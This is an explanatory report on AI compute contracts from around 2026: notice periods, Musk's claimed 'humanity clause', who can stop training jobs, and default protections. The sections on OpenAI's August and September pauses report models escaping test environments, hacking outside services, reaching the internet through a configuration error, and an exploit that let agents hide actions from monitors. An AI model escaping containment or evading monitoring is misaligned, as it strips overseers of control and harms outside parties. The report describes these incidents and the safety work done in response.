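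Ninety days is a short time to replace a data center. SpaceX took 122 days to bring the first cluster online at Colossus, which is in an existing factory, and 91 days at Colossus II. It considers both exceptionally fast. Anthropic would therefore need to find machines already running, or close to it. If it couldn't, it would have to serve fewer customers or train its models more slowly. It also buys capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so it would still have some computing power if SpaceX gave notice.

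SpaceX would lose a lot of revenue by giving notice. One customer accounted for 34.5 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and IBTimes UK cites a Bloomberg report that the customer was Anthropic. But Musk has explained the short term by saying that SpaceX might need the compute back, presumably for its own Grok models. SpaceX might decide that those models are worth more than the rent.

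On 11 November an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts suggested that the SpaceX deal would not last beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but he expected the opposite. By 17 November there was no report that either side had given notice.

SpaceX has similar terms with Google. According to a June filing described in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs until June 2029. Either party may end the contract on 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026. Google could also end it if SpaceX delivered the chips late.

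These short notice periods are not typical of Anthropic's other suppliers. Infobae, citing Data Center Dynamics, reports that Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft mostly can't be cancelled unless one party commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. These contracts give Anthropic more security but less freedom to leave, and it must pay for the capacity whether or not it uses it.

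### Musk's right to reclaim the compute

Musk has also claimed a right to take back compute, separate from the 90 days' notice. In May 2026 he wrote on X that he had spent time with senior people at Anthropic and was impressed by their efforts to make Claude good for humanity. Willison quotes a condition Musk added shortly afterwards: "We reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if a customer's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity."

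It is doubtful that the contract contains this condition. Fortune (2026) reported that the condition appeared in a reply on X, not in the press release, and that it was unclear whether it was in the contract. Euronews (2026) also found no confirmation that it was. NDTV nevertheless described it as an alleged "Humanity Clause" in the contract that would let Musk evict Anthropic "in a heartbeat".

The clause doesn't appear in the published extracts and summaries of the two companies' filings. The passages that Willison and Stocktwits quote from SpaceX's prospectus describe termination on 90 days' notice but no test of harm, and Infobae's account of the exit terms in Anthropic's prospectus doesn't mention one either. A prospectus only summarizes a contract, so the clause could still exist, but Musk's post is weak evidence for a right that would matter so much to Anthropic's investors.

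A post on X cannot ordinarily add a term to a signed contract. Contracts of this kind usually include a clause making the written agreement the whole agreement, as CoreWeave's contracts with OpenAI and Meta do. If SpaceX's contract has such a clause and no term about harm to humanity, Musk's statement would not give SpaceX a right to act before the 90 days were up.

If the clause exists, its effect would depend on who decides what counts as harm. Willison presumes Musk would. A contract can give one party that decision, but courts in the United States generally expect the party to make it honestly and not as a pretext. If SpaceX reclaimed the chips the week it needed them to train Grok, Anthropic would have a fair argument that harm to humanity was not the real reason.

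If the contract didn't say who decides whether there was harm, SpaceX would probably have to prove it in court, which could be very difficult without a definition. If someone used Claude to commit fraud, for example, the lawyers would have to argue about whether the fraud was an action of the AI and whether harm to a few victims was harm to humanity. A judge might look at the negotiations to see what the companies meant. The judge might also find the phrase too vague to enforce, though courts prefer to give a contract some meaning if they can.

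An undefined standard would favor SpaceX in practice because it controls the machines. It could switch them off the day it announced its decision, but Anthropic might need months or years to win a ruling that the decision was wrong. Anthropic's lawyers would have wanted a definition, a warning and time to fix the problem. Musk mentioned none of these, which is another reason to doubt that he was quoting a contract.

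From early 2027, SpaceX could give notice without a reason and avoid a trial over the humanity clause. It would need the clause only to act faster than the notice period allows. Musk has played down the idea of using the compute against Anthropic. When an X user claimed in July that Musk could cripple the company, Musk replied "That's not my style", according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Says He Was Wrong About Anthropic, Calls It AI Leader*. Even if he meant it, Anthropic probably could not enforce the remark.

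### Switching off a customer in breach of contract

A supplier can still suspend a service after promising not to. Like Oracle at Abilene, CoreWeave can turn off a customer's servers remotely. It can also block their network connection or send a technician to unplug them. OpenAI could not reverse any of this from its own offices.

OpenAI's first remedy would be damages, which normally include the extra cost of replacing the service. If prices had risen by 20 percent since the contract was signed, as they had for the GPUs that Oracle rented out again in 2026, a customer that had been paying $100 million a month would pay $120 million for equivalent machines. It would lose $20 million a month, or $200 million if ten months remained on its contract. A supplier that broke the contract just to charge a new customer the higher price would owe much of the gain in damages.

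The larger loss might be the income OpenAI could have earned with the machines. CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI generally rules out claims for lost revenue and caps total damages at an amount that CoreWeave redacted. Neither restriction applies to wilful misconduct or gross negligence. A deliberate shutdown sounds like wilful misconduct, and if a court agreed, CoreWeave could face a claim for far more than the machines cost to rent.

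A New York court would hear the case and might not agree. In 1994 the state's highest court considered a similar exception in a software contract between Metropolitan Life and its supplier Noble Lowndes. It held that a company that deliberately breaks a contract for economic gain has not necessarily acted wilfully under such a clause, because the exception was for conduct meant to harm the other party. CoreWeave would therefore face more legal risk if it cut off OpenAI's service to harm it than if it did so to earn more from another customer.

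Meta would be worse off in the same situation. Its agreement with CoreWeave rules out claims for lost profits, business interruption and the cost of a replacement service. The public text contains no general exception for wilful misconduct, though CoreWeave blacked out part of the relevant clause. New York courts generally refuse to enforce such limits when a company has caused harm intentionally or through gross negligence, so Meta could still argue that they don't apply.

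Damages might come years later, so OpenAI would probably also ask for an injunction, a court order to turn the machines back on. To get one before trial in New York, a customer generally has to show that it is likely to win, that it would suffer harm money could not repair, and that granting the order would be fairer than refusing it. OpenAI could argue that nobody else had tens of thousands of connected chips available and that it would lose users permanently. CoreWeave would answer that this was an ordinary commercial loss that could be calculated in dollars.

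A judge might well leave OpenAI to claim damages if it could move its work to Oracle or Microsoft within a week, but OpenAI would have a much stronger case for a court order if there was no spare capacity anywhere. A judge can also issue a temporary order within a day or so to keep things as they were until a fuller hearing. Both companies have agreed to use the courts in Manhattan and to do without a jury, so they would have less to argue about at the start.

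After an injunction, CoreWeave's staff would still have to restart the servers, and a court could fine the company for contempt if they refused. By then OpenAI's jobs would have stopped, and OpenAI could resume them elsewhere only if it had stored copies outside the machines CoreWeave had switched off.

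## The end user: who starts and stops the jobs, and what stopping costs

OpenAI can probably stop its own work at Abilene without asking Oracle. An employee cancels the job remotely, and the servers stay on for the next one. In 2026 OpenAI twice paused some of its most important training, and there is no report that a landlord or supplier took part either time.

### What the customer runs on a rented server

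On a bare metal service, the customer installs the operating system and holds the passwords and digital keys to the servers. It also runs the scheduler, a program that assigns each job to a set of servers. To stop a job, an engineer with the right credentials cancels it through the scheduler, which then ends the job's programs on every server in the set, normally after they have saved a checkpoint.

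Under its contract with CoreWeave, OpenAI alone is responsible for everything it deploys or manages on the machines and for all activity on its account. If it learns that one of its users has broken the rules, it must make reasonable efforts to suspend that user. CoreWeave provides technicians for physical work, such as replacing a failed part.

OpenAI also controls its model weights, the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone with the weights, the right software and enough suitable chips can run the model, so a company that keeps copies at a second site can restart it there. But while a model runs at a rented site, its weights are on the supplier's machines. CoreWeave has promised not to look at OpenAI's data, but a dishonest technician might still be able to copy the weights if OpenAI had not encrypted them well.

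In a managed cloud service, the supplier runs more of the software. The customer submits a job through the supplier's system, which finds machines for it and starts it. Services differ, but they usually divide the work as follows:

| Task | Bare metal | Managed cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Customer | Supplier |
| Administrator credentials | Customer | Supplier, which gives the customer more limited accounts |
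| Job scheduling | Customer | Supplier's software, on the customer's instructions |
| Stopping a single job | Customer | Customer or supplier |
| Stopping whole servers | Customer or supplier | Supplier, or the customer through the supplier's system |

A managed cloud supplier can cancel one training run without stopping the customer's other jobs. A bare metal supplier generally can't see separate jobs, so it would have to shut down or disconnect whole servers, and it might not know which ones the run is using.

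### What the supplier can see

The contract lets CoreWeave collect usage figures, but not in enough detail to reveal OpenAI's data or confidential information. Its list of these figures doesn't mention power draw, but whoever runs the building has to measure that anyway to avoid overloading the electrical equipment and to check the utility's bills.

A GPU at full load uses several times as much power as an idle one, so the meters show a drop within seconds when a large job stops. The pattern of power use can also suggest what kind of work the chips are doing. Training tends to keep thousands of servers at a similar, high load for days or weeks, with short dips when the job saves a checkpoint. The load from people using ChatGPT rises and falls with the time of day.

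A power meter can't show what a model is learning. If OpenAI promised to pause one kind of training and used the chips for another, the meters might show no change. At Abilene, Oracle can probably see how busy each server is, while Lancium and AEP Texas would see only the total load at the substation. None of them could check that promise without OpenAI's help.

CoreWeave also depends on OpenAI for some security information. If OpenAI discovers a security incident that affects CoreWeave's systems, it must try to report the incident promptly, and within 72 hours at most. CoreWeave must monitor its own systems for break-ins and leads the investigation there, while OpenAI investigates its own environment. If an AI agent escaped from OpenAI's software into CoreWeave's, CoreWeave might hear about it three days after OpenAI did, unless it detected the agent itself first.

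### OpenAI's August pause

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then stopped several kinds of work at different times, as it explained on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

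Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then went through the workloads one by one. Some restarted under new controls, but in mid-August others were still paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. It gave priority to safety and alignment work.

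OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards the attempts that succeed. OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. It restarted the large run on 28 August, as it later wrote in *Path to Astra*.

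OpenAI says in its August statement that its own staff decide whether to stop work. When its monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI doesn't mention Oracle, CoreWeave or any other supplier in the statement, or identify the data centers where the work stopped.

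### The September pause and its end

The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the model reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to be offline. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models in response.

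OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It did not announce the restart until 23 October, so for about three weeks outsiders could have believed the pause was still in force. OpenAI now trains these models without internet access and intends to do so until it has adequate safeguards.

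OpenAI kept using some of its chips during the pause to run teams of AI agents that attacked its own defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Business Standard describes the computing power used for this testing as vast. OpenAI must have exempted the test agents from the pause or used less capable models for them.

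The tests also exposed a weakness in OpenAI's control over its jobs. Its agents found ways to escape their restricted environments and move between systems. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. But METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported an exploit that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, though The Straits Times notes that METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

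OpenAI stops its jobs through software, so an agent that took over the scheduler or stole an administrator's credentials could interfere. As a fallback, Oracle could turn off the servers or the plant staff could cut their power. OpenAI would have to notice the problem and call them, because they could not recognise it from their own instruments.

### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic paused some of its training in the same summer. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is software in which a model practises, such as a simulated computer network. Anthropic could switch one off without a supplier's help and train the same model on other tasks.

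| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Length | Role of landlord or supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned run | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | Two weeks; the largest run stayed on hold until 28 August | None mentioned by OpenAI |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Security tests with AI agents | 11 days | None reported |
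| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments; external cyber evaluations | Other training, presumably | Several weeks | Not known |

All three pauses were voluntary, so suppliers had no reason to resist them. The suppliers may have known more about the pauses than the companies have published. A sudden fall in demand at a large campus can cause problems for the grid, so OpenAI may well have warned Oracle before stopping a big job.

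### What happens to the freed chips

A company that stops a training run keeps its chips and usually has other work for them. Anthropic treats its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anthropic says its customers have consistently wanted more computing power than it has, so if it stopped one training run, it could use the chips to answer more of their requests.

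An AI company that stops training can use the chips to serve users instead, but only as far as demand allows. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of it went to training, research and internal use, and the remaining $3 billion or so to serving customers and free users. If Anthropic stopped all its training and research, it would need nearly three times as much work from users to fill the same chips. Demand might not be that high at current prices, so halting all training would probably leave many chips idle, though pausing one project probably would not.

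Safety work also uses some of the freed capacity. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the model use it monitors. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also giving more computing power to research on how its systems reason and act.

An observer at the fence might therefore notice little difference during a pause, since the electrical transformers would still hum. Oracle would also keep sending its bills. To check that OpenAI had stopped a particular run, someone would need access to its job records or an evaluator inside the company.

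### Several suppliers and four kinds of chip

Anthropic rents or leases chips through several companies, so no single landlord can shut it down by closing one site. It uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) describes a "coordination layer", software Anthropic wrote to distribute work across all four types of chip. Anthropic says this lowers its costs and makes it less dependent on any one supplier. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) adds that Anthropic assigns work to whichever chips are most productive for it.

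Spreading work across several sites protects Anthropic as a company better than it protects any single training run. If one site fails, Anthropic can fairly easily send customer requests to another that has room and already has a copy of the model loaded. Training is harder to move because the chips in a large run usually need to be close together. Anthropic would have to restart the run from a checkpoint at another site. If that site had a different kind of chip, engineers might also have to adapt the software and check that the model still learned as expected.

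Losing one large supplier would still hurt Anthropic. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers have delivered everything. SpaceX's full fee of $3.1 billion a month is $37.2 billion a year, or 36 percent of that total. SpaceX's share of the computing power may be smaller, since it probably charges more for a contract with a short notice period.

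Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing capacity, but they also develop competing models. Anthropic warned investors that these companies' interests "may not be fully aligned" with its own. Because Anthropic has several suppliers, it can move some of its work if one raises prices or withholds capacity. OpenAI has a similar advantage, because it buys from CoreWeave and others as well as Oracle.

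### How much Anthropic must pay regardless

A company that pauses its work usually still has to pay for the chips. Reuters reported on 29 September 2026, based on a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus, that Anthropic planned to spend at least $518 billion with six partners over a decade and that about 80 percent of it was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use (CNA, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*).

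The 80 percent can be worked out from the individual deals. Anthropic had promised at least $252.5 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and it had $161.2 billion of equipment leases connected with the chip company Broadcom. Together these come to $413.7 billion, or 80 percent of the $518 billion total. Most of the rest consisted of up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX, largely cancelable at 90 days' notice, and over $20 billion for AMD's chips.

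Anthropic has since increased its minimum payments to the three cloud companies. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the figures from the amended prospectus of 2 November.

| Supplier | Draft reported in September | Public prospectus, 26 October | Amendment, 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $111.1 billion | $114.5 billion | $121.3 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | $110.0 billion | $110.0 billion |
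| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | $44.9 billion | $44.9 billion |
| Total minimum | $252.5 billion | $269.4 billion | $276.2 billion |

The total for all purchases and leases has grown much faster. Anthropic left it blank in October, put it at $895.4 billion on 2 November and raised it to $900.9 billion on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Almost all of it is for computing. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) notes that the $895.4 billion excluded another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments because those deals had no fixed amount.

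Reuters' 80 percent should not be applied to the new total. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that Reuters' estimate and a later one of $807 billion were calculated on different bases. The three cloud minimums and the Broadcom leases now come to $437.4 billion, just under half of $900.9 billion. The true fixed share is probably higher, because Anthropic also has contracts with smaller suppliers, such as Nscale, that it can cancel only in limited cases.

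Much of this money falls due only as suppliers deliver the capacity, so a campus that is late or never opens may cost Anthropic little. In the 12 months after 30 September 2026, $70.7 billion is due. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $17.0 billion, so the amount due is slightly more than a year's revenue at that rate.

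Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, which would put heavy pressure on its margins if demand slowed. A long pause that delayed a new model could have the same effect, because customers might move to a competitor while Anthropic still had to pay for the computing it had committed to.

### Two idle weeks

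SpaceX's full fee of $3.1 billion a month gives an idea of what idle chips cost. If the fee is due regardless of use, the cost of paying for idle chips is

idle cost = monthly fee × 12/365 × days idle × share of chips idle

For two weeks with every chip idle, that gives

$3.1 billion × 12/365 × 14 × 1 ≈ $1.43 billion

or about $102 million a day. If Anthropic found other work for 90 percent of the chips, the cost would fall to about $143 million. At the original $1.25 billion a month that Willison quoted, two fully idle weeks would have cost about $575 million.

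SpaceX's contract with Anthropic is not public, but a fixed monthly sum suggests that Anthropic pays for access to the machines rather than for the hours it runs them. The contract could still include credits for outages or other deductions that the published figures leave out.

The $1.43 billion is two and a half times Anthropic's operating loss for the third quarter, but Anthropic would owe that fee whether or not it paused. By pausing, it would lose the work the chips could have done. If they had been serving customers, Anthropic would lose revenue within days. A pause in training would delay the model, and the financial cost of that delay is much harder to estimate.

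A minimum like Google's gives Anthropic more flexibility than a monthly fee like SpaceX's. If Anthropic has spent less than $121.3 billion when the Google contract ends in July 2033, it must pay Google the difference. If it had spent $115 billion, for example, it would owe another $6.3 billion. It could make up for two idle weeks in 2026 by using more later, unless the contract also sets yearly minimums. Under SpaceX's monthly fee, it could not recover the lost weeks.

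A customer can't easily rent out its idle chips. Under its contract with CoreWeave, OpenAI has exclusive use of the machines it reserves, so CoreWeave can't fill them with another customer's work. OpenAI may not resell the service unless CoreWeave agrees. If CoreWeave suspends the service, OpenAI usually stops paying. The main agreement doesn't excuse OpenAI from paying when it stops its own jobs, though the confidential order forms could. It is unclear whether OpenAI would still owe fees during a suspension it requested on security grounds, but CoreWeave is unlikely to have meant to let it pause for free.

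Anthropic could afford a short pause. According to figures in CNN Chile, it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. That would cover nearly two years of payments at the current rate if it had no other expenses. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic also offers about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which may soon raise another $56 billion to $63 billion before expenses.

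Pausing some training could even save some money. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. If it used the chips from the paused training to serve customers, it might need to buy less short-term computing.

Competition may be a stronger reason to keep training than the fees. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will not slow down on its own and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to improve its own AI. By its own account, OpenAI accepted "great cost and delays to frontier research" when it paused training in August. It paused again a month later, and both times it resumed training within weeks.

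## Default and bankruptcy: what lenders, chip owners and guarantors may take over

An AI company that pauses its training still owes its suppliers. If it stopped paying them, they could fall behind on their rent, and their landlords could then fall behind on their loans. Whoever goes unpaid can eventually end the contract, but lenders and guarantors often have a right to take the defaulting company's place in the contract first. They have good reason to use that right, because idle chips bring in no revenue.

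### When the end user stops paying

CoreWeave must give OpenAI a confidential number of days to pay an overdue bill before suspending service. It must also consider its lenders, because it has borrowed against OpenAI's promise to pay.

CoreWeave set up that loan through separate companies. According to CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026), it transferred its side of an OpenAI order, known as Phoenix 1, to a subsidiary. The subsidiary and a sister company are the borrowers, and CoreWeave guarantees the debt. When CoreWeave announced the $2.6 billion loan in 2025, it said that substantially all the sister company's assets secured the debt.

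The borrowing companies hold chips the way a property company holds a building. If CoreWeave went bankrupt, its other creditors would have no direct claim on OpenAI's payments for Phoenix 1. But the borrowing companies probably have no technicians or data center of their own, so they would still need CoreWeave's staff and buildings to keep OpenAI's servers running.

The lenders have some influence long before a default. The borrowers may not change an important project contract in a way that seriously harms the lenders. For other changes that matter to the lenders, the borrowers need consent from Morgan Stanley and MUFG, the banks that arranged the loan, as long as each still holds more than half its original share. The banks can't refuse unreasonably. So if OpenAI asked to stop paying during a halt in training, CoreWeave would probably have to consult its banks before agreeing.

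Since February 2026 the loan has also included a monthly test of whether OpenAI's order is bringing in what CoreWeave predicted:

contract realization ratio = (amounts billed or received + new equity) / projected payments

The ratio covers three months and must not fall below 0.85. Hypothetically, if CoreWeave projected $100 million a month but suspended OpenAI for one month, it might bill $200 million over the three months against the $300 million projected, a ratio of 0.67. It would then have to add $55 million of new equity to bring the ratio back to 0.85. From 28 October 2026, it can use that remedy for no more than three months in any four.

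Unpaid bills count in the ratio once CoreWeave has sent them, so CoreWeave could pass the test while OpenAI paid nothing. Suspending the service could make CoreWeave fail the test, because OpenAI doesn't pay for service lost to a suspension. A second test, of whether the borrowers' income comfortably covers their loan payments, doesn't begin until October 2027.

The ratio also compares three months of bills with the payments projected for the same months a year later (a "net 360 basis" in the loan document). This suggests that OpenAI has about 360 days to pay a bill. If so, it could use the servers for most of a year before any of CoreWeave's bills became overdue, although any advance payments would reduce the risk.

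If the borrowers defaulted, US commercial law would generally let the secured lenders tell a customer to pay them directly. The lenders could also seize and sell the chips, provided they could do so without a breach of the peace. Or they could take over the borrowing company, if its owner has pledged the shares, as the title of CoreWeave's pledge agreement suggests. That would disrupt OpenAI least, because its order would stay with the same company.

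U.S. Bank's trust company holds the security and acts on the lenders' instructions. It would need someone to run the servers, and CoreWeave would be the obvious choice. If OpenAI had permanently stopped paying, the lenders would want a new customer on the same machines as soon as possible. The servers would probably keep running, or restart within weeks, for a different customer.

Lenders have since accepted more risk on the chips themselves. In August 2026 CoreWeave closed another $2.6 billion loan, which lasts about five years but is backed by customer contracts that average about three. In the loan's final two years, the lenders depend on CoreWeave finding new customers for aging chips. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) reports that the lenders charge 5.5 percentage points above the benchmark rate, compared with 2.25 points on a March loan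 backed by stronger contracts.

### When the supplier stops paying rent

CoreWeave's landlord at Ellendale can end the lease over unpaid rent after giving notice and time to pay. The lease, which Applied Digital filed, doesn't list bankruptcy as a default. The rights of CoreWeave's colocation customers are subordinate to the lease, so customers who paid CoreWeave on time could still lose their space if CoreWeave didn't pay its rent.

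Google has promised to step in at several other campuses if Fluidstack, which rents them, can't pay. Much of this capacity is for Anthropic. ServerNews reports that Anthropic will use Google's TPU chips in data centers that TeraWulf and Cipher Mining own and Fluidstack manages. Asianet Newsable describes a similar deal at River Bend, a Louisiana campus that the miner Hut 8 is building for Anthropic.

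The size of Google's promise varies considerably. Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces $3 Billion in Contracted Revenue for 10-Year HPC Data Center* (2025) gives the figures for Cipher's Barber Lake campus in Texas, and Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf Expands Data Center Partnership With Fluidstack* gives them for Abernathy, also in Texas.

| Campus | Value of Fluidstack's commitment | Google's backstop | Share |
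|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | $6.7 billion over 10 years | $3.2 billion | 48% |
| Barber Lake | $3 billion over 10 years | $1.4 billion | 47% |
| Abernathy | $9.5 billion over 25 years | $1.3 billion | 14% |
| River Bend | $7 billion over 15 years | Obligations for the base term | Possibly all |

In return for taking this risk at Lake Mariner, Google initially got the right to buy about 41 million TeraWulf shares at one cent each, according to TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025). When the deal grew, its rights rose to about 14 percent of the company, according to Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements With Fluidstack*.

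TeraWulf has filed the form of Google's agreement for Abernathy, and Law Insider's *Recognition Agreement* is a copy of the signed one for Barber Lake. Their terms are nearly identical. If Fluidstack misses its rent, the landlord must notify Google before trying to end the lease. Google has the option, but not the obligation, to save the lease by stating within 15 days of the default notice that it will pay, and then paying within 30 days of a correct invoice.

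A longer process starts if the rent stays unpaid or Fluidstack becomes insolvent.

| Stage | Time | What Google and the landlord do |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 90 days | They try to agree on a new tenant. If they fail, Google owes the rent for this period, possibly at a discount |
| Check | 30 days | Google confirms the default and chooses whether to take over the lease |
| Takeover | 15 days | Google becomes the tenant and pays Fluidstack's overdue rent |
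| Or termination | Up to 60 days | The lease ends at once. The landlord has 45 days to send a bill and Google 15 days to pay a termination fee |

During the first six years, Google can choose termination only if the equipment installed in the building can use less than half of an agreed amount of power. Otherwise, it must take over the lease. In the third year, for example, it would have to take over a full building but could pay to get out of a mostly empty one. If Google says nothing and termination isn't available, it gets the lease. If Fluidstack is late but not insolvent, Google can also keep paying the rent and delay its choice.

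The termination fee goes directly into an account arranged with the landlord's lenders. In return, Google can receive a share of the landlord company equal to the fee divided by the total project cost. For example, a hypothetical $500 million fee on a $2 billion project would give Google 25 percent.

The landlord can wait through most of this without losing money, because either Google or a new tenant covers the rent for the 90-day search. A power cut is therefore unlikely, but it remains possible because the agreements mainly restrict the landlord's right to end the lease and leave it most of its other remedies against Fluidstack.

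If Google takes over, it must offer Fluidstack's largest customers up to 12 months' further use of the space on commercially reasonable terms. At Abernathy this covers customers that need at least 160 of the planned 168 megawatts, so only a customer using nearly the whole site would qualify. The offer also covers whoever owns that customer's equipment, which would help a company that leases chips to Anthropic. After 12 months Google could keep the halls for itself, but it might prefer to sign a new contract with Anthropic, since it is one of Anthropic's investors.

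The agreements don't give the customer a right to those 12 months if Google pays the fee and leaves. Anthropic would have to negotiate with the landlord, who would probably welcome a customer whose chips were already in the building. Until they reached a deal, Anthropic could be running its models there without anyone having clearly agreed to let it stay.

At Lake Mariner, TeraWulf's subsidiary signed agreements with unnamed providers of property for the site. These providers may also fix Fluidstack's defaults and, in some circumstances, take over its leases. Google's promise there takes effect only when each lease begins, so it does not cover a building that is never finished.

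### When the property company stops paying its lender

Lenders try to secure the rent before the landlord can spend it. TeraWulf's *Exhibit 4.1*, an agreement with bondholders, includes a reserve account for loan payments and "lockbox arrangements" for Fluidstack. A lockbox is an account that receives the tenant's rent and pays it out in an agreed order, usually with lenders among the first to be paid. A property company can still miss a payment because its tenant has failed or construction cost too much, but it can't easily spend the rent on something else.

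The terms of Abilene's construction loans are private, including how long the borrower has to fix a missed payment. After a default, Texas law lets a lender whose mortgage permits it sell a commercial property without going to court, on the first Tuesday of a month, with at least 21 days' notice. Abilene's lenders would more likely negotiate for months first, or ask a judge to appoint a receiver, a neutral manager who collects the rent and looks after the buildings.

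A foreclosure sale can wipe out a lease that ranks below the mortgage. A non-disturbance agreement would protect Oracle from this. CoreWeave's lease at Ellendale is a typical example. It ranks below the landlord's mortgages only if each lender promises to recognize it after a foreclosure, and CoreWeave promises in return to accept the buyer as its new landlord.

CoreWeave was careful about this at Ellendale because the Japanese bank SMBC already had a mortgage on the property when CoreWeave signed the lease. CoreWeave could cancel the lease if the landlord didn't obtain SMBC's promise by a confidential deadline, unless the landlord repaid the bank or otherwise freed the property from the mortgage.

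The servers would very likely keep running through a foreclosure, because a tenant in good standing is valuable to whoever buys the buildings. The new owner might replace the company that maintains the plant, and a careless handover could cause outages. OpenAI probably has no non-disturbance agreement of its own at Abilene, but it would hardly need one while Oracle's lease survived.

Control can also change hands if a landlord defaults on its own lease of the land. At Abernathy, a company called Aligned owns about 120 acres and leases part of them to Fluidstack's landlord. If the landlord defaulted on that ground lease, Fluidstack could take over the ground lease, and if Fluidstack didn't act in time, Google could. Google would then be Fluidstack's landlord. It could also keep or drop the contracts for running the site, all of which must allow termination on 60 days' notice or less, so it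 could end up choosing who operates the pumps and breakers.

ServerNews reported that in July 2026 TeraWulf sold its 50.1 percent stake in the venture that is Fluidstack's landlord at Abernathy to investors led by Fluidstack. The tenant and landlord are now so closely linked that both might fail together. Google seems to have foreseen this risk, since its agreement requires Fluidstack to enforce the lease as if the landlord were an unrelated company and lets Google have the landlord's compliance audited twice a year.

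### Broadcom's promise to the chip owners

Anthropic also leases chips from companies that exist mainly to own them. On 26 October 2026 it announced a $63 billion arrangement of this kind. Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone will finance a new company that buys Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and leases them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which summarizes Fortune's reporting.

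If Anthropic doesn't meet its lease obligations, Broadcom covers the difference between 72.5 percent of the outstanding amount and the price the equipment sells for:

Broadcom's payment = 0.725 × amount outstanding − sale price

Broadcom pays nothing if the result is negative. With an invented $10 billion outstanding, the formula gives these results:

| Equipment sells for | Broadcom pays | Loss left for the chip owner and its lenders |
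|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $7.25 billion | $2.75 billion |
| $4 billion | $3.25 billion | $2.75 billion |
| $8 billion | Nothing | $2 billion |
| $10 billion | Nothing | Nothing |

The chip owner and its lenders bear losses up to 27.5 percent of the amount outstanding, and Broadcom bears any losses beyond that. UA.News puts Broadcom's maximum loss at about $43 billion once the equipment is operating. That implies about $59 billion outstanding, slightly less than the full $63 billion.

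Broadcom guaranteed a larger share of the debt in an earlier deal. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a company that has about $35 billion of debt and leases Google's chips to Anthropic. Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of that debt, or 83 percent.

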